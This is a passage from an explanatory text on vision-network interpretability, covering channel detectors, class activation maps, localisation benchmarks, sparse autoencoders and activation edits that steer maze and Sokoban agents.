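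Most of this discrepancy arises because Monarchs are rare. There were 580 other images for each Monarch, so a detector that found every Monarch and wrongly accepted 5% of the other images would accept 29 wrong images for every right one. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a measure that removes the effect of rarity, averaging the share of aeroplanes above a threshold and the share of other images below it. Their aeroplane channel scored 85.6% on ImageNet photographs. By the same measure, the Monarch unit would score 95.5%. The unit separates Monarchs from other images well, but a strong response from it is still poor evidence that a particular photograph shows one.

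Gale and colleagues also examined channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 were in one of three bus classes. The table shows five of these channels.

| Network | Training labels | Overlap score | Buses among the 100 strongest responses | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
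| VGG-16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0.08 | 58 | 125.7 | 22.0 |

None of the bus channels reached the 75% precision required in 2014. But by chance, fewer than one of the 100 strongest responses would be to a bus, so 58 is a strong preference. Some of the responses counted as errors may be correct, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, and a street scene labelled "traffic light" can contain a bus.

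The channel with no buses among its strongest responses shows how much results can differ between the tests, which use different images and thresholds. Suppose a channel has the value 5 on buses, 9 on accordions and 0 on everything else. In a collection of labelled street scenes, it marks only the buses, so its overlap score is high. In a collection with 100 accordions, the accordions produce the 100 strongest responses, so the precision for buses is 0.

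Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors, but accept that this depends on how strictly one defines the term. Their results show that a single channel is an unreliable guide to what an object is. Their tests do not measure whether a channel shows where the object is, because they reduce each image to one number per channel. The overlap score depends on location, but it combines the error of marking images that lack the object with the error of marking the wrong place in images that contain it. A more direct test would take only images that contain a bus and measure how often the channel's strongest cell lies on the bus.

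An imperfect channel can still matter to the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing highly selective channels makes a network worse at recognizing specific classes.

### Class activation maps

A classifier can combine many imperfect channels, and when it ends in global average pooling, one can work out how much each cell contributes to the result. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called the resulting heatmap a *class activation map*. Let fₖ(i) be the value of channel k in cell i, N the number of cells, and wₖ the weight that the final linear layer gives to channel k for some class. The class score is the weighted sum of the channel averages:

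score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

score = (1/N) Σᵢ M(i), with M(i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i)

M is the class activation map. It applies the classifier's weights to each cell separately, and its average equals the class score, apart from any constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

A small example has a row of four cells and two channels, one for floppy ears and one for grass. The class "dog" has a weight of 3 for ears and 1 for grass.

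| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Map for "dog" | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The classifier's dog score is 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5, which is also the mean of the map. The map is highest at the ears, but the grass supplies 8 of its 20 points because grass raises the dog score.

If the ears move to cell 4 and the grass to cells 1 and 2, the map becomes 4, 4, 0, 12, but the score is still 5. A class activation map can therefore show where an object is even though the step from map to score doesn't use position.

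Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of several classifiers with global average pooling, then trained them further on ImageNet labels. They also removed some late layers so that the final maps had about 14 by 14 cells. In each map, they kept the cells above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected group. An answer counted as correct if one of its five guesses had both the right class and a box that matched the object closely enough.

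| Network | Trained on boxes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, class activation map | No | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet, class activation map, adjusted choice of boxes | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Some of these errors are mistakes about the class. On a separate set of images, the class activation maps had an error of 43.0%, and the correct class was missing from the network's top five in 13.2% of cases. So when the top five included the correct class, the box was right about two thirds of the time. ImageNet objects tend to be centred, so a fixed box in the middle of the image would also be right in some cases, and the maps contribute less than the two-thirds figure suggests.

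The maps tend to highlight the parts that best identify a class, such as the head of a hen, instead of the whole object. Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to reduce this problem, because every part that responds raises the average, whereas only the strongest response affects a maximum. The difference was small, and the error with global max pooling was 45.3%.

### How much later methods improved on the maps

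Researchers then tried to make the maps cover more of each object, for example by hiding its most distinctive part during training. The share of images for which both the top predicted class and the bounding box were correct rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) called these gains illusory in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*.

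The methods were supposed to learn location from class labels alone, but their designers used labelled boxes to choose settings, sometimes from the test images. One important setting is the threshold that turns a map into a box. In the four-cell example, a threshold of 20% of the maximum keeps cells 2 to 4, while 40% keeps only cell 2, where the ears are. Only the second box fits, although the map and the network are the same in both cases. The 2015 study raises the same concern, because Zhou and colleagues adopted an adjusted way of choosing boxes after it improved results on the validation images.

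Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of labelled boxes for tuning (ten images per class on ImageNet), tried 30 random combinations of settings for each, and scored each method at its own best threshold. None of the five later methods improved much on class activation maps. A network trained directly on the tuning boxes did better than all of them. The comparison undermines the later methods' claimed progress but leaves the original results for class activation maps largely intact.

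They also argued that class labels alone cannot determine where an object ends. Suppose ducks nearly always appear on water and their feet are rarely visible. A patch of water may then be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing feet. If so, even a map that gives every patch the right probability of the label will score the water higher than the feet, and no threshold can include the feet and exclude the water. More pictures of water without ducks would help, but a better network would not.

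Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, confirmed how much weakly supervised methods depend on bounding boxes. Localisation became significantly worse when they selected models by class labels and set the threshold from the image alone. Automatically generated boxes restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Whether a cell describes the pixels beneath it

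All of these methods enlarge a feature map and lay it over the image, which assumes that a cell's value describes the pixels beneath it. But the receptive field of a cell in a late layer can cover most of the image, so the cell's value may depend on distant pixels.

In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the receptive field matters in practice. They took the images that activated a channel most and covered one small square of 11 by 11 pixels at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image. They recorded how much each square changed the channel's strongest response, centred the resulting maps on that response, and averaged them. These are the widths for the scene-trained AlexNet:

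| Layer | Possible width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 pixels | 17.8 pixels |
| Pooling 2 | 67 pixels | 37.4 pixels |
| Convolution 3 | 99 pixels | 52.1 pixels |
| Convolution 4 | 131 pixels | 60.0 pixels |
| Pooling 5 | 195 pixels | 72.0 pixels |

In the deepest layer, the region that mattered was little more than a third as wide as the receptive field. This supports a loose form of the assumption, because a strongly active cell usually responds to something nearby. But the method uses only the images that activate a channel most strongly, and a small square cannot reveal an influence spread thinly over a large background.

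Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, used a harsher test to look for such influences in classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of the image. Such a network stores vectors, called prototypes, and compares each one with the values in every cell of its last feature map. The closest match counts as evidence for a class. The user sees a box around the top 10% of the map of match scores and naturally assumes that the pixels in the box produced the match.

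Sacha and colleagues kept the pixels in the box fixed and searched for the small changes outside it that weaken the match most. If the match depended only on the box, no such change could affect it. Using photographs of birds, they measured how far the box moved, how much the match weakened, whether prototypes of other classes then matched more strongly, and how much accuracy fell. In one example, changes outside the box weakened the match by 75%.

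This shows that the explanation can be wrong, but not how often ordinary backgrounds make it wrong, because the search finds the worst case. The proposed remedy is to process each training image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalise differences between the two match maps. The BagNets from the section on moved objects limit the problem by design, since each of their cells depends on a patch of at most 33 by 33 pixels.

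A misaligned map can still encode the object's position. The filter [1, 0, 0] from the section on theory copies each cell's left neighbour, so after six such layers a white pixel in column 1 produces an active cell in column 7. A heatmap that overlays this map on the image marks the wrong end of the row, but a probe could recover the correct column by subtracting 6. Misalignment is therefore a greater problem for heatmaps than for trained decoders, which can learn to correct a consistent offset.

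### Looking for directions instead of channels

The rotation experiment suggests looking for concepts in combinations of channels. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes most methods that do this without labels as versions of one factorisation,

A ≈ ZD

where each row of A holds one set of activations, each row of D is a direction that stands for a concept, and Z records how strongly each concept is present. If D contains the direction (1, 1) and a cell's two channels hold (3, 3), that concept has a strength of 3. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such a factorisation with more directions than channels, while keeping most strengths at zero.

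When each row of A comes from one cell, putting the strengths back into the grid gives one map per concept. The directions then represent what is present, and the grid shows where. But the experimenter imposed this separation by treating cells as separate examples, so it isn't evidence that the network separates the two in its own computation.

Work on convolutional networks has so far concentrated on what an object is rather than where it is. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, whose layers apply filters of several sizes side by side. In one layer, colour features came largely from the one-by-one filters, while features for animal parts drew about half their strength from the five-by-five filters. This makes sense because a one-by-one filter covers a single location, which is enough to identify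 a colour but not a paw.

Not every learned feature has a clear location. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), which studied transformers, warns that interpreting a feature from the images or patches with the strongest responses works only if the feature is spatially localised. Position may also be split among several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a comparison with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. If networks represent continuous properties in the same way, a sparse autoencoder would find many features that each cover part of the range, rather than one that rises steadily with the property. An object's x coordinate would then be spread over several channels, each responding to a different part of the range.

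A network can also have the separation built in. *ConceptVAE* (2025) describes a convolutional network for ultrasound images of the heart that assigns one concept from a fixed list to each cell of a coarse grid. A later block adjusts the concept's appearance to fit the image. The concept represents the "what" and its cell the "where", but the concept assigned to a cell can still depend on pixels outside that cell. This is because the early layers alone have a receptive field of 17 pixels, and more convolutions follow before the concept is assigned.

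## Editing activations to see what a network uses

A channel's activations can move with an object across the image without changing the network's output. In the toy classifier of bars, this was easy to explain because the last step was a plain average. In a large trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations the later layers use, so researchers change some of them and measure the effect.

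The crudest change is *ablation*, which sets activations to zero. If the output gets worse, it depended on something in those activations, though not necessarily position. *Resampling* replaces them with the network's activations for another image, which keeps the values realistic. A direct edit changes the activations to encode a position the experimenter chose. This is the most specific test, because if the later layers use position in that form, the network should behave as if the object were in the new place.

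Researchers often train a probe and then edit the activations along its weights. Such an edit can fail to change the network's behaviour even if the network uses position. Suppose unit 1 encodes an object's column with some noise and later layers use it, while unit 2 encodes the column exactly but no later layer uses it. A probe trained on both units puts all its weight on unit 2. Editing along the probe's weights then changes the decoded column from 2 to 5 but doesn't affect behaviour. Changing unit 1, which the probe ignores, would affect it.

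### Removing position channels from a segmentation network

In their 2021 work on global pooling, Islam and colleagues also ablated channels in DeepLabv3, a semantic segmentation network trained on street photographs. To find channels that encode position, they ran each photograph and its mirror image through the network, averaged each channel over its map, and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much the average changed. They then set the highest-ranked channels to zero without retraining, and scored the network with the same overlap measure as in their earlier segmentation tests.

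| Channels removed | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Removing 500 of the highest-ranked channels did more than twice as much damage as removing 500 random ones. But the ranking may not isolate position, because mirroring a photograph also reverses the direction a car faces. A channel for left-facing cars would therefore rank highly wherever the cars were.

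Islam and colleagues knew that asymmetric filters could cause this problem, and they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters, but this control can't solve it. For any image, a network with mirrored filters produces the same maps as the ordinary network does for the mirrored image, except that the maps themselves are mirrored. Averaging over each map removes that difference, so the control repeats the original comparison, apart from small misalignments caused by subsampling.

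The ranking also favours channels with large values. A channel that averages 10 on a photograph and 9 on its mirror image ranks above one that averages 0.5 and 0, although only the second clearly distinguishes the two images. Removing channels with large values may do more damage whatever they encode, so a fairer control would remove random channels with similarly large values.

Islam and colleagues also looked for channels tied to one side of the image. They took photographs in which all the pedestrians were on the left and ranked the channels by how much their averages fell when the image was mirrored. Removing the top ten left-side channels lowered the score in the left half by 0.6 points, while removing the top ten right-side channels lowered it by 0.08 points. According to their supplement, removing right-side channels did more harm in the right half. This is better evidence that the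 network uses location, because general damage should affect both halves. Orientation could still explain part of the effect, since the photographs come from Germany, where oncoming cars appear on the left and usually show the same side to the camera.

The same kind of ablation affected three pedestrian detectors unevenly. Removing 100 highly ranked channels raised their error over all pedestrians by 4.0, 1.7 and 1.3 points, while removing random channels raised it by 1.6, 0.3 and 0.5 points.

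### Placing an activation in a maze

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by editing activations directly, because they can then predict a particular new behaviour instead of a worse score. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made such edits in a network with 15 convolutional layers. The network receives a picture of a maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to staying put. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the maze's top-right corner.

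When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the two places diverge, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the maps and found 11 channels whose active cells followed the cheese, so they did not need a probe to read these channels.

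They first tested the channels by resampling, replacing the activations of the 11 channels in each of 200 mazes with those from a different maze. They then checked whether the most likely action changed at the square where the two routes diverge. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour partly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% must come from something else.

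A second measure gave weaker support. Averaged over all free squares in 30 mazes, resampling changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same, so most of the change was unrelated to the cheese. The average probably includes many squares where the cheese makes little difference to the best move. Resampling 11 other channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively, so location had no apparent effect there.

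For the direct edit, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a target square in the maze. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

To measure this over many targets, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk directly to each target. Longer paths are less likely simply because they have more steps, so the measure is the geometric mean of the step probabilities:

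path probability = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. For example, steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.52. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without error only about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6%, though it could still arrive after a detour.

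Placing real cheese on the target steered the agent better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese, outside the 11 channels. The edits may also have been less effective because they only roughly imitate the activations that real cheese produces. They raise one cell per channel by a fixed amount that the researchers had tuned, while real cheese may affect several neighbouring cells.

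Even so, the edits are strong evidence that the network uses a place code. The experimenter chose where to send the agent by choosing which cell to activate, without supplying numerical coordinates. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues took the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations often made the agent ignore the cheese. In the examples they examined, the difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. We would expect this of a place code, because removing activity from one cell leaves the activity in other cells intact.

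The 11 channels do not explain the agent's attraction to the corner or why it is harder to steer to some places. The edits raised the path probability at all distances from the route to the top-right corner, but they worked less well for targets farther from that route. Shared weights allow a channel to mark the cheese in places where it never appeared during training, but the later layers may not have learned to use a mark there. The learned coordinate readouts failed at unseen positions for a similar reason. Competition from the corner could also explain why the edits worked less well for farther targets.

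### Reading a plan one square at a time

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban encodes where future events will happen. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, which solved 97.3% of new test puzzles, is convolutional and recurrent, meaning that it carries activations forward from one move to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 channels on an eight-by-eight grid that matches the board.

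Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction had five possible values, the four directions and "never". Each probe used the 32 activations in the cell matching the square, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger version used the three-by-three block of cells centered on that cell and had 1,440 weights.

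The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the five answers, both for these probes and for the same kind of probe trained on the raw board.

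| Prediction | Cells used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's approach | 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The larger probe helped far more on the raw board than on the network's activations, which suggests that most of the information about a square is in its own cell. The scores also rose during the network's training, so the architecture alone does not explain them.

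These probes do not need to learn coordinates. If the probe at row 3, column 2 predicts that the agent will push a box to the right, that prediction comes from the cell's 32 activations, and the location comes from where the experimenter applied the probe. The same 160 weights serve all 64 squares, so an example from one square trains the probe for every other square. A linear readout that took the whole grid and output a box's column would need 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 weights, and the weights for squares without training examples could be wrong. The high scores in the table therefore show that the network stores a square's future in the matching cell, but not that it represents the square's position as a number.

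Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the whole grid to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. Those probes had 10,240 weights but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. This suggests that the network stores its plan by place and not as a numbered list of moves. The result doesn't directly compare the two designs, because these probes predicted when a move would happen instead of where.

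### Editing the plan

To test whether the network used this plan, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They added the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the cells along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the cell where the long route began. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. They used 200 puzzles about the agent's route and 200 about the route of a box.

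| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. The trained edits did better in every case, but only by about 25 points for boxes in the first layer.

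Higher probe accuracy did not mean that edits worked better. The one-cell probe predicted box pushes best in layer 2, but edits to the box's route worked best in layer 3. Box pushes were also easier to predict than the agent's approach, but harder to change.

### Channels that hold the plan

A network with the same basic design, trained separately on ten-by-ten boards, has individual channels from which the plan can be read without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and classified 59 as path channels. For example, a "box right" channel is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Another eight channels mostly mark the targets, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent.

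Each channel's active cells can be offset from the squares they describe by a fixed amount of up to two squares. Edits and heatmaps both have to account for this offset.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing what they carried over from the previous move and letting the network recompute them from the current picture. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. But the test provides little evidence about whether the network uses the target channels, because the network can use the picture to recompute where the targets are.

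They also edited the plan at 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent took a chosen alternative action. For comparison, they edited the activations along the weights of trained probes.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the probes had found a representation that predicts the agent's moves but does not cause them. They explained that the probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as in the example of the two units. The results for the agent's moves support this, but for box moves the difference is about as large as the uncertainty. "Not causal" is also too strong for a probe whose edits work 82.5% of the time. The scores for agent moves are low partly because the agent channels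 matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also included moves in which it was.

Editing channels that hold only the next action gave success rates of about 99%. These channels come just before the output, so the results provide little evidence about how the network represents places.

The weights between the path channels explain how the network can plan without coordinates. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 5, so the agent has to push it right from columns 2, 3 and 4. The "box right" channel starts with activity at the box, and a filter repeatedly copies it one cell to the right:

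```
start          0 1 0 0 0 0
one step       0 1 1 0 0 0
two steps      0 1 1 1 0 0
```

In a place code, moving right means shifting activity by one cell, rather than adding 1 to a coordinate as in a value code. A convolution can make this shift with the same weights everywhere, as the filter [1, 0, 0] did in the section on theory. The real network also works backwards from the target, and other filters handle turns. Negative activations stop the path at walls and targets. In one puzzle, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations near a wall positive, and the planned path went through the wall.

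Both Sokoban networks could also obtain absolute position. Bush and colleagues' network feeds pooled activations back through separate weights for each cell, and the other network receives an extra channel that marks the border of the board. But a network doesn't need either of these to extend a path.

If the planning mechanism doesn't depend on coordinates, it should also work at positions outside the training board. The network's fully connected output layers can't accept a larger board because they have a separate weight for every cell. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) extended the network to much larger puzzles by replacing those layers with a probe of 135 parameters, which predicted the next action correctly 77.9% of the time. On very large boards, long paths tended to fade before they were complete. In the 2025 study,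 multiplying the filters that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, sixteen times the area of its training boards.
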